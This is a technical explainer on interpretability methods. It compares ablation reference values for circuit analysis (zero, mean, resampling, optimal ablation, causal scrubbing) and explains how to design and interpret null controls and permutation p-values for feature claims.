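| Optimal | The constant that changes the output least | All information about *x* | Whatever single value suits the task best | A general lean towards common answers |

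Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can harm performance. The first, deletion, removes information the model needs, and is the only one that measures what the component contributed. The second, spoofing, inserts false information, so the model either treats *x* as a different input or receives contradictory signals that never occurred together in training.

### The case against zero, means and resampling

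Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, call zero "an arbitrary value to the model", even though it looks like absence. Nothing in training makes zero a neutral output for an MLP block. Zero is easier to defend as a reference value for a dictionary feature, which is inactive on most inputs, or for an attention head that usually attends to an attention sink and so outputs almost nothing.

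Zeroing many components can also improve the performance of those that remain. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) kept selected attention heads in multilingual models and set all the others to zero. Faithfulness varied more than when the other heads were set to their mean values. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, a comparison set of heads sometimes scored higher than the proposed circuit, although removing the comparison set did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that zeroing removed heads that interfered with the answer, or that the heads were redundant.

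A component's average output may be a value it never produces. If a component outputs +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, its mean on a balanced dataset is 0, which represents neither. Mean ablation can also hide a component's importance. Suppose a backup component takes over whenever the main one is inactive, and the main one's average output is close to zero. Replacing the main component's output with its mean would activate the backup and leave the model's output unchanged. If the main component's output on another prompt were used instead, the backup would stay inactive and the error would appear in the model's output.

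Replacing activations with their mean can also preserve information about the task. *Circuit Compositions* (Mondorf, Wold and Plank, 2024) searched for circuits for ten text-editing operations, such as copying or reversing a string, using both zeros and means as replacement values. The means came from examples of a single operation, so they could still carry the information that the task was, say, copying. The paper kept the original means when testing a circuit on another operation, so some of the circuit's apparent skill on a related task could come from the means substituted for activations outside it.

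Resampling avoids impossible averages, but it inserts content from the donor prompt. In the indirect-object task, the retained components may carry "John" and "Mary" while the replaced ones carry "Gary" and "Nora", an unusual combination of individually ordinary activations. A common remedy is to pair each prompt with a donor that differs in only a few words. This reduces the conflict but doesn't remove the information the two prompts share, and Li and Janson point out that such pairs are hard to construct for many tasks.

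*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) defends mean ablation on practical grounds. If a component doesn't matter, replacing its activation with any value it ordinarily takes should not change the model's behavior. This is a stricter test than replacing it with the mean, and the researchers found it much harder to pass. They used means instead, arguing that the loss in faithfulness is acceptable. They add that mean ablation gives more complete circuits than activation patching. This is likely because patching preserves what the two prompts have in common, so the search can leave out the components that handle it.

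Researchers usually add Gaussian noise to the token embeddings rather than to a component. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) uses noise with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. On 500 indirect-object prompts, adding noise to the repeated name reduced the average probability of the right answer from 0.481 to 0.129. How much information remains depends on the strength of the noise, and noise that is small compared with an activation may have no effect.

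### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson start from the question of how well the model could have done without a component. The replacement must not depend on *x*, and any loss that a better replacement could have avoided should not count against the component. They therefore use the constant

*a*\* = the value of *a* that minimises the average of L(M(*x*, *a*), M(*x*)),

where M(*x*) is the model's normal output, M(*x*, *a*) is its output with the component fixed at *a*, and L measures the difference. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

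No replacement that is independent of *x* has a lower expected loss than the best constant. Resampling, for example, draws a value at random, so its expected loss is an average of the losses for different constants, and the best constant's loss cannot be higher than that average. In the toy model, with squared error as the loss, the average loss is 12 for zero, 1.78 for resampling, 1.33 for the mean and 0.89 for the best constant, which is 1.67.

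On the indirect-object task, ablating a typical component of GPT-2 small with its optimal constant caused 11.1% as much loss as ablating it with zero, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as using the mean. Li and Janson conclude that most of what the older methods measure is spoofing. The optimal constant gives the lowest loss by definition, so only the size of these differences is informative.

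Comparing rankings of components gives better evidence. Li and Janson treated matched donor prompts, with only the names changed, as the best earlier standard. The ranking from optimal ablation correlated at 0.907 with the ranking from this standard, compared with 0.828 for resampling, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. Zero ablation therefore changed which components looked important, as well as how important they looked.

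They also used the method to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the Eiffel Tower being in Paris. They hid the subject of the sentence with either noise or an optimal constant, restored the activations of five neighbouring attention layers at the last token, and measured how much of the lost probability returned. With noise, the best group of layers restored 20.2%, and groups around layers 15 to 23 restored 7.0% on average. The contrast was much sharper with the optimal constant, at 42.6% and 1.7%. Before any activations were restored, the model still gave the right answer a probability of 12.3% with noise and 8.7% with the constant.

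The results for whole circuits should be interpreted with more caution. With 1,000 edges kept, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 62% less loss than the best under mean ablation and 88% less than the best under resampling. But the search adjusted the constants and the circuit together. Constants fitted to a task can't reveal which prompt the model is processing, but they can favour common answers or compensate for faults in the circuit. If nine out of ten answers were "yes", a constant that pushed the model towards "yes" would have a low loss. Optimal ablation is best treated as a lower limit on a component's importance.

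### Causal scrubbing

In 2022, Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* used resampling to test explanations. It treats a component as unimportant if its output contains no information about the current input that is relevant to the task. The model may still use that output, since replacing it with huge numbers would break any model. The most direct test is to replace the component's activation with its activation on another random input, which has all the usual properties except the link to the current input.

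An explanation also includes claims about the components that do matter. Suppose the input is three numbers, and the hypothesis is that one activation represents whether the first number is greater than 3. We should be able to replace that activation's value on (5, 6, 7) with its value on (8, 0, 4), because both inputs start with a number greater than 3. The algorithm works backwards from the output. At each step, for each activation the explanation names, it picks a random input that agrees with the original input on the named property. For everything else, it picks any random input. It then measures how well the model performs.

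The score is 100% if the loss equals the normal model's, and 0% if it equals the loss after shuffling the correct labels. For a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, two partial hypotheses scored 88% and 84%, and their combination scored 72%. For a two-layer model that continues repeated sequences, the standard account of the mechanism scored only 35%. Adding more routes for information to that account raised the score to 86%.

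More specific explanations permit more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy. Testing the combined hypothesis for parentheses could mix activations from up to 51 inputs in one run. Some of the lost performance might therefore come from contradictions between those inputs, although a complete explanation should have specified which inputs must match.

Even an explanation that passes the test may be wrong. The test cannot distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. An explanation can also score better by ignoring components that normally suppress a useful shortcut, because scrambling those components may improve performance. One of the researchers later wrote that they had been wrong to think they knew how to interpret the scores.

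### The indirect-object circuit under other references

Wang and colleagues reported a faithfulness of 87% for the indirect-object circuit they discovered. They replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over prompts containing three unrelated names, using a separate average for each token position. Miller and colleagues repeated the test, changing one choice at a time.

Resampling from the same prompts gave systematically lower scores than averaging over them. The difference was clear when whole components were replaced (*p* = 0.00001) but not statistically significant when edges were replaced. Replacing edges gave much higher scores than replacing components. The median was well above 100% with edges and specific token positions, the setting closest to the original hypothesis. Other combinations gave scores below 0%. Scores also rose as the averages covered more prompts.

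The scores even depended on the order of the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing. Dividing first and then averaging the percentages gave higher scores, as it does in the toy model. With the mean as reference, the three prompts score 200%, 100% and 100%, which average 133% instead of 120%. In the real data, some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent because the full model's logit difference, which is the denominator, was small.

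Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only each token's position, which is the same for every input. The circuit includes this edge if ablation sets its value to zero, which destroys the position information, but not if ablation resamples the value, which leaves the information intact. Earlier researchers had tested three automatic search methods that used resampling against a "true" circuit defined with zeros, and the methods had seemed to fail. All three were perfect when measured against the circuit defined with resampling.

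The size of a circuit for real behaviour can also depend on the reference value. *Circuit Breaking* (Li, Davies and Nadeau, 2023) searched GPT-2 for edges whose removal would reduce toxic text. The search removed 12 edges when it replaced their activations with zeros and 84 when it used means, with a similar effect. The two goals of the search were also weighted slightly differently in each case, so the reference value may not explain the whole difference.

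### Circuits that looked specialised

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, asked whether models use different circuits for rare and common words. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words, so the words' meanings played no part. The researchers extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using resampling, four frequency bands and a mixed control. The circuits differed between bands, which looked like specialisation.

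To test this, they took the edges found in all five conditions as a shared core and added the edges found in only one band. If the added edges were specialised, they should help their own band more than the others. With resampling, they helped their own band slightly but significantly more in every model (*p* at most 0.028). With means, the advantage was not significant in any model (*p* at least 0.093), and with zeros it almost disappeared. The table gives the gain on a circuit's own band minus the gain on other bands, calculated from the published averages.

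| Model size | Resampling (points) | Mean (points) | Zero (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 2.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 160 million | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| 410 million | 1.6 | 6.8 | −0.1 |
| 1 billion | 2.8 | 6.9 | 0.0 |
| 1.4 billion | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.1 |

Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that resampling probably produced the advantage. The table supports this less well than the *p*-values suggest. In the three largest models, the average advantage was larger with means than with resampling, so the lack of significance is weak evidence that the advantage disappeared. The shared core alone also scored close to zero with means in these models, which makes the gains harder to interpret. With zeros, these models performed near chance and the added edges raised accuracy by less than half a point on any band, so there was almost nothing to compare. The clearest evidence comes from the 160-million-parameter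 model, where the added edges raised accuracy by 12.7 points both on their own band and on the others.

Other results make specialisation unlikely anyway. Only 1 to 2% of the band-specific edges appeared in all three repeated extractions. With resampling, these edges helped the other bands 81 to 97% as much as their own. A second search method found no consistent advantage either. As a positive control, the researchers trained small models to use two different mechanisms, and their tests detected the difference.

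### Circuits tested with zeros and means

Li and Subramani studied six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. They wanted to know whether a task's circuit is necessary and whether it is specific to that task. For necessity, they compared ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of the same size and mix of components:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

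If a model scores 80% normally, 60% without the random set and 20% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. The specificity gap is the accuracy drop from ablating the task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits. The main experiments used zeros as reference values and were repeated with averages over corrupted prompts.

| Measure for circuits of heads and MLP blocks | Search method | Zero | Mean |
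|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Necessity | RelP | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Specificity gap (points) | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Specificity gap (points) | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |

The choice of search method mattered far more than the reference. Across all pairs of tasks, the drops in accuracy under the two references had a correlation of 0.97. These circuits were necessary but hardly specific with either reference, so the arbitrary choice of zero does not explain their lack of specificity. Circuits of single neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 27 to 29 points when the reference was zero, and their correlation between references was lower, at 0.80 to 0.86.

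However, zero and the mean are both constants, so a result that holds for both could still change under resampling. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) made a somewhat broader comparison on problems whose worked examples all give answers that are one too high. Ablating a set of attention heads with zeros, with means or with activations matched to each problem made the model stop adding the extra 1 and give the ordinary sum every time.

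### Artifact or different question

Miller and colleagues argue that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". Researchers should use zeros if they want the circuit to include the mechanism that predicts a name will come next, and means if they take that prediction for granted and want to know how the model picks the right name. Li and Janson, by contrast, think there is one best answer to what a component contributes, and that any additional loss is spoofing.

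These positions are more compatible than they sound. Optimal ablation addresses how to remove information about the current input with the least side effect, but it doesn't determine whether information shared by all inputs is part of the task, because a constant can preserve that information. This is why zero ablation and mean ablation give different results in the toy model, and neither result is an artifact.

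A disagreement between zeroing and resampling is more plausibly a difference in what they test if researchers can name the information involved and predict the direction of the disagreement beforehand. In the compiled transformer, researchers who knew that the edge carried only position could have predicted that it would appear necessary under zeroing but not under resampling. An artifact should have other detectable effects. If a resampled model often outputs the donor's name, the donor is influencing the answer. If zeroing a component harms unrelated tasks just as much, the damage is probably general.

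Sometimes neither explanation applies, because ablating with one of the reference values damages the model so badly that no effect could appear. This is the most likely explanation for the zeros in the larger Pythia models. An effect's disappearance under a harsher ablation is evidence of an artifact only if the ablated model could still have produced the effect.

### Reporting several references together

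Researchers can test one fixed circuit under several references to see how much its score depends on the reference. They can also repeat the search under each reference to see how much the circuit itself changes. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) takes the first approach, which it calls an operator audit, and keeps its sets of attention heads fixed while changing the intervention.

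*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) is a good example of such a report. It looks for backup heads in GPT-2 small, which take over when the main heads of the indirect-object circuit fail. Its ranking of heads identified the backups with an AUC (the same as AUROC) of 0.941 to 0.974 when the replacement values were zeros, means, resampled activations or noise. Ablating one head at a time gave 0.603 with zeros and 0.753 with means. Even the new method's lowest score was well above both of these, so the choice of reference cannot explain its advantage. The paper also reports which 96 prompts supplied the replacement values and how it averaged over token positions, both of which could affect the result.

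A report on a circuit should include the scores at both ends of the scale. In an invented example, the full model has a logit difference of 4.

| Reference | Everything replaced | Random set kept | Circuit kept | Faithfulness, with everything replaced as 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 10% |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 87% |
| Resampling | 0.0 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 70% |

The random set should match the circuit in size and type of component, and its components should be active on these prompts, as with random features in steering. Here the random set scores barely above 0%, so the circuit's 70 to 87% is not due to its size alone. The circuit's low score with zeros as reference values suggests that it depends on information that all the prompts share. It seems to pick the right name once the rest of the model has established that a name comes next. Averaging the three scores to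 56% would hide this dependence, and no experiment produced that figure.

The report should also include the spread of scores across individual prompts, since a good average can include some scores far above 100% and others below zero. It also helps to ablate the circuit itself and report the remaining performance with each reference value. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy*, this second test exposed the set of heads that had scored well only when all the other heads were set to zero.

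## What passing or failing a null control shows

A tool passes a null control if its result on the null input stays within a limit set beforehand, and fails if it doesn't. Either outcome supports a conclusion only if the null input lacks the property the tool is meant to detect, shares the suspected artifact with real inputs, and goes through the same procedure. The tool must also be sensitive enough to find the property where it exists.

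When all four premises hold, failing the control shows that the tool can give its usual answer when the property is absent, so the same answer on a real input is weak evidence. Passing makes the suspected artifact an unlikely explanation of the real result. The table shows what can happen when one premise is false.

| False premise | What a pass may mean | What a fail may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The null input lacks the property | The tool missed something that was there | The tool was right, as a tool that found the prompt's content in FLUX's padding would be |
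| The null input shares the artifact | The control could not reveal the artifact, as a grey image cannot reveal a response to fur | The tool reacted to an oddity of the null input that real inputs lack |
| The procedure is the same | The artifact comes from a step that the null run left out | The artifact comes from a step that only the null run included |
| The tool is sensitive enough | The tool finds nothing anywhere | The fail stands, because low sensitivity cannot explain a positive result |

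Researchers can easily break the premise that the control and the real analysis follow the same procedure without noticing. Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026) argue in *Phantom Evidence* that a control must repeat the whole analysis, including any step that picks the best result. If one analysis looks convincing by luck with probability γ, the best of *m* independent analyses does so with probability 1 − (1 − γ)^*m*. With γ = 2% and 20 analyses, this is 33%. A team that searches 20 layers for its real result but runs the null input only at the winning layer would estimate the risk at 2%.

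They also describe what a null control measures. The strength of a piece of evidence is the ratio

Λ = P(convincing result | property present) / P(convincing result | property absent)

A null control estimates the denominator of Λ, which is the pass rate for genuine results divided by the pass rate for spurious ones. In one illustration, software reconstructs what a person saw from a brain scan. Suppose 95% of genuine reconstructions look realistic, but so do 90% of spurious ones, because the image generator makes everything look realistic. Then Λ is only 1.06, and collecting more realistic-looking examples would not fix the test. If the test were to pick out the true picture from 100 candidates, genuine reconstructions might succeed 90% of the time and spurious ones 1%, giving a Λ of 90.

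### From null scores to a p-value

Suppose the "dog" feature scores 0.8 on a photograph, and 3 of 99 null inputs score 0.8 or more under the same procedure. The formula that compared BERT with its random copies then gives the p-value:

*p* = (1 + number of nulls scoring at least as high) / (1 + number of nulls) = (1 + 3) / (1 + 99) = 0.04

If the photograph were just another null input, its score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it would have a 4% chance of being in the top four. The p-value is therefore the probability of a rank at least this high if there is nothing to find, not the probability that there is nothing to find.

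*More Permutations Do Not Always Increase Power* (2026) explains that the added 1s count the real score as one of the 100. Without them, meaningless results pass too often, as Phipson and Smyth (2010) show in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. With 20 nulls and a threshold of 0.05, dividing the count by 20 lets a result pass if no more than one null matches or beats it. A meaningless result does this in 2 of 21 cases (9.5%). With the 1s, a result must beat all 20 nulls to pass, which a meaningless result does in 1 of 21 cases (4.8%).

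Adding nulls can make a real effect harder to detect. To be significant at the 0.05 level, a score must exceed every null whether there are 19 or 38, but with 39, one null can match or exceed it. Numbers such as 19, 39 and 99 therefore work best, because they allow a p-value of exactly 0.05.

Suppose researchers test 1,000 features this way and none of them responds to dogs. About 40 will still have a p-value of 0.04 or less, and each will look as convincing as the example above. The dead salmon's active voxels arose in the same way. The strictest common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. No feature can reach this with 99 nulls, because the smallest possible p-value is then 0.01, and reaching 0.00005 would take at least 19,999 nulls.

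A milder correction limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted features. Enkhbayar's knockoffs limit the same share without using p-values. With a limit of 5%, the usual version of this correction accepts the *k* features with the lowest p-values, where *k* is the largest number for which the *k*-th lowest p-value is at most *k* × 0.05/1,000. With 99 nulls, no p-value is below 0.01, so it accepts either at least 200 of the 1,000 features or none.

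Leaving out the 1s matters most in such large searches. Phipson and Smyth give the example of 30,000 genes, each tested against 1,000 random relabellings of the data. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will score higher on the real data than on every relabelling and get a p-value of exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction for multiple testing. A dictionary with 30,000 features would have the same problem.

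### Why one blank image gives no error rate

A tool's error rate is the share of null inputs on which it gives a false answer, so one image is not enough to estimate it. With one null, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. A single fail still shows that the artifact exists, but a single pass is very weak evidence that the tool is sound, and even 20 passes out of 20 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14%. The null inputs must also differ in relevant ways, since 99 grey images that differ only in shade will share most of their faults.

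*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) shows the difficulty of working with few controls. It tested dictionaries on models that researchers had trained to have quirks, and used noise floors, scores that only 5% of controls should exceed. It had seven control scores for each floor, so it fitted a curve to them and took the curve's 95th percentile. Some floors were above every control score, while others were below several of them.

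Epidemiologists use many more negative controls. Bots and colleagues describe two studies that used 37 and 67 of them to estimate the typical size and direction of the bias. *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* gives ingrown nails as an example of a negative control in a comparison of two blood thinners, since neither drug should cause them. The researchers fit a bell curve to the apparent effects on all the controls. If its centre is not zero, the method is biased, and they compare the real result with this curve instead of with zero.

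Researchers using this approach have to assume that the bias in the main result comes from the same bell curve as the biases in the controls, but they do not have to show that each control shares the main result's bias. An interpretability team could similarly run its labelling procedure for dozens of concepts that it knows are absent from its images.

### Subtracting a null score

Subtracting the grey image's score gives the contribution of dogs (0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1) only if the score is the sum of that contribution and an artifact that is the same in both images.

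The feature might instead take the larger of two signals, one for plain grey areas and one for dogs. A grey image then scores max(0.7, 0) = 0.7, and a dog in front of a grey wall scores max(0.7, 0.8) = 0.8. Subtracting the grey image's score leaves 0.1 for the dog, although the same dog would score 0.8 without the wall.

*Negative controls* makes the same objection in epidemiology. The bias in a control may differ in size, or even direction, from the bias in the main result, especially if the two use different scales. Dividing by the null score, as contextual calibration does, replaces the assumption that effects add with the assumption that they multiply.

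Researchers can test for additivity by pasting the same dog into several backgrounds that score differently on their own. If the dog always raises the score by about the same amount, subtraction is reasonable. Otherwise, reporting both scores is safer.

### An empty model that passed

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient*, from October 2026, examines what a pass establishes. It distinguishes a descriptive test, which decides whether to accept a candidate explanation, from a consequence test, which checks something else that should be true if the explanation is right. It then defines three rates:

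- **Null acceptance** is the share of deliberately empty candidates that the descriptive test accepts. It should be close to zero.
- **Positive acceptance** is the share of known genuine candidates that the descriptive test accepts. It should be close to one, and it exposes a test that achieves low null acceptance by rejecting everything.
- **Consequence agreement** is the share of accepted candidates, leaving out the nulls, that the consequence test supports.

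The clearest failure comes from physics. Scientists often describe a complicated system with fewer variables, and they commonly require closure, meaning that the simplified variables predict their own future. Researchers tested a model that turns every state into zero. It always predicts zero and is always right, so it passed the closure test on 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It failed on the other five only because their equations are undefined at the point that the software used.

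A consequence test checked whether the simplified variables preserved measurements chosen in advance. The empty model failed it on all 129 chaotic systems. On 24 constructed systems with known answers, 47 of 72 null candidates passed the closure test, but none passed both tests. All 24 genuine simplifications passed both. When software had to estimate the simplification from the system, 17 of 24 passed both. No simplification passed both tests on the 129 chaotic systems, so those results can't show that a good one would pass.

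Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure of similarity between neural networks, has a comparable gap. It compares two sets of activations without using any proposed mapping between them, so randomly rotating a mapping that translates one model's activations into another's ruins the translation but leaves the CKA score unchanged. In Pythia models, a descriptive test that accepted a mapping if either the CKA score was high or the translation was accurate accepted 12 of 20 nulls. The consequence test changed an activation in one model, translated the change, and checked whether it had a similar effect on the other model's output. It rejected all the nulls and accepted the genuine mapping in all four pairs of models.

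### A dictionary test that rejected every null

In the study's dictionary experiment, by contrast, a descriptive test rejected every null. The researchers trained dictionaries on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They labelled each feature with the next token that was most enriched when the feature was active. The test accepted features with an enrichment above 4, meaning that the token was more than four times as common as usual.

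For each dictionary, the nulls were a random direction, a feature with its coordinates scrambled, a feature with added noise and a feature that was almost never active. The test rejected all 16 nulls. They were easy to reject, because none had an enrichment above 1.2. Even the features with added noise lost almost all of their original enrichment, which was at least 137.

The consequence test ablated each accepted feature on new text and measured the increase in the model's prediction loss, Δ*L*:

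*S* = (Δ*L* where the labelled token comes next − Δ*L* elsewhere) / standard error of the difference

A feature counted as supported if *S* was above 1.96 and the loss on its own token increased. Each feature had three matched controls from the same layer, with similar activity but different labels.

The researchers selected the 150 most enriched features from each dictionary. Of these 600, they could test only 405, mainly because the labels of the others were too rare in the new text. Ablation supported the claim that a feature specifically helps to predict its labelled token for 45% of the 405 features and 0.5% of the matched controls. Enrichment is therefore informative, but more than half of the tested features lacked this support.

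The labels could also lack support because the ablation test missed real effects. As a positive control, the researchers ablated the direction that should matter most for each labelled token, as measured by the model's gradients. The test detected 90% of these directions in Pythia-160M, but only 7% at layer 8 of Pythia-410M and 55% at layer 16. At layer 8, the ablation damaged the labelled token less than other tokens in 93% of cases. The lack of support for features in Pythia-410M is therefore weak evidence against their labels.

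In Pythia-160M, where the positive control worked, ablation supported 40% of features and none of the matched controls. Even there, the 90% figure may overstate how sensitive the test is to ordinary features, because the gradient directions were chosen for their strong effect.

Results were more favourable when the researchers instead activated features where they were normally silent. Of the 405 features, 65% helped to predict their token in this test, and 70% had support from at least one of the two interventions. The activation test had no matched controls, so general disturbance could explain some of its successes.

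The researchers set their main measure and a rule for withdrawing the claim before the first run with matched controls, then revised the analysis after seeing the results. In the first run, ablation supported 46% of features and 7% of controls, so the main contrast does not depend on the revisions. The very low rate of 0.5% for controls does partly depend on them, because a feature's controls counted as supported only if at least two of the three were. With one control per feature, the rate was 2%.

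### When the control itself misleads

One of the three pitfalls Kamitani and Shirakawa describe is that researchers cannot always remove the property under study and preserve everything else. A dog affects much of a photograph, including its textures, shadows and perhaps the position of its owner. A control image without any of these matches the original poorly, but one that keeps them still contains evidence of a dog. In such cases, several imperfect controls can at least indicate how large the artifact might be.

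A badly designed control can also create false positives. For example, if researchers erase dogs with editing software, the edits may leave smooth, dog-shaped patches. In a test where a tool must pick the right image from several candidates, the wrong images may differ from the right one in brightness or subject, so the tool can succeed without the information the test is meant to detect.

The remaining pitfall is quoting an error rate without its conditions. The rate may be low on new photographs from the same collection but much higher on photographs from another camera. Kamitani and Shirakawa therefore recommend stating which kind of null produced the rate and how much the test data differed from the original data.

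*What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) shows how much results can depend on the kind of null. An AI system tested 141 hypotheses about how models of gene activity arrange genes internally. About 27 had positive results against their main null control, but fewer than 15 survived the strictest comparison, which required a score to exceed the highest threshold from any type of null. One hypothesis was that the genes form loops. In lung data, the evidence for loops was significant in 11 of 12 layers when the null shuffled the activations. It was significant in none of 24 tests when the null rewired the links between neighbouring genes but kept each gene's number of links.

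Counting nulls can exaggerate how thorough a test was. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* groups its nulls by what they preserve and reports an effective number of types, so six variants of one empty candidate count as one type.

### Several explanations for the same data

Suppose a finding beats every random network and every shuffled label. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* still calls this "a very low bar", because several incompatible explanations may all clear it. The underlying problem is identifiability. If *P*(θ) is the distribution of data that explanation θ predicts, the true explanation is identifiable only if

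θ ≠ θ′ implies *P*(θ) ≠ *P*(θ′)

A test can distinguish between two explanations only if they predict different results. Suppose a network has two parallel routes to an answer, and either is enough on its own. A circuit with only the first route reproduces the answer as well as a circuit with only the second. Both beat any number of random circuits, so testing more random circuits would not help to choose between them.

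The paper recommends stating which questions an explanation must answer, which forms it may take and how to measure its errors. Researchers can then look for experiments for which the remaining explanations predict different results, and report all of those explanations if they find no such experiment.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a result of this kind for dictionary features. As a simple illustration, suppose a model's activation is (*x*₁, *x*₂), and *x*₂ is zero for every prompt in the data. The outputs *F* = *x*₁ and *F* = *x*₁ + 5*x*₂ are then identical on all the data, so any score based on these activations and outputs is the same for both. But raising *x*₂ to 1 leaves the first output unchanged and increases the second by 5, a difference that no null control on the same data could reveal.

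Real activations vary in many directions, but a small set of prompts covers few of them. Guo and colleagues compared at most eleven prompts at a time, and nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the directions in which those prompts differed. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature ranked first by a standard statistical score barely changed this probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. They picked this example after the main analysis, but the general pattern was similar. Predictions from the model's gradients had the right sign for 91 to 97% of ablations, compared with 17 to 35% for those from a linear probe.

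An intervention shows whether changing the feature matters, but may not show what the feature does. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Temporarily silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the birds' song, yet the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing seems to disturb other regions that the song needs. Ablating a feature could similarly disturb other parts of a network.

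### A protocol for one feature

The "dog" feature can serve as a worked example. Apart from its scores on dog photographs, grey and black, the results below are invented.

1. **State the claim and its consequence.** The claim is that the feature is active when a photograph shows a dog, and that the classifier uses it to answer "dog". The team decides in advance that null inputs should score below 0.1 on average.

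2. **Repeat the search on null data.** The team found the feature by searching 1,000 features for the largest difference between dog photographs and others. It now shuffles the "dog" labels 99 times, repeats the entire search each time and records the best difference. The real difference beats all 99, so *p* = 0.01. This already accounts for the 1,000 features, because every shuffle had the same chance to pick a winner.

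3. **Choose a null for each suspected artifact.** Blank images in several colours test the resting value, carpets test fur-like texture, and empty parks test the background. Carpets and parks score below 0.1 and black scores 0, but grey scores 0.7. The label "dog" fails.

4. **Run a positive control on the same images.** Pasting a dog into the black image raises the score from 0 to 0.8, so the feature does respond to dogs. On grey, the score only rises from 0.7 to 0.8, so the team does not subtract.

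5. **Investigate the fail.** The team tests photographs of fog and bare walls. They score 0.6, so the response to grey is not confined to artificial images. The new label is "dogs or plain grey areas", and the team tests it on photographs that it has not used before.

6. **Test the consequence.** The team ablates the feature in new dog photographs and measures the fall in the classifier's score for "dog". It does the same for control features that are equally active. *PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained on physics equations, chooses ten controls with the most similar average activation and direction length. Ten can give a p-value no lower than 1/11, or 0.09, so the team uses 19. The "dog" feature has a larger effect than all of them, which gives *p* = 0.05. The team repeats the test with a different ablation reference, because the effect may depend on that choice.

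7. **Report every null, including the failures.** The report should include the original label and the reason for changing it. Without that record, a team could keep widening a label until it passed. "Dogs, plain areas, textures or outdoor scenes" would survive almost any null control, because hardly any image would count as a null.
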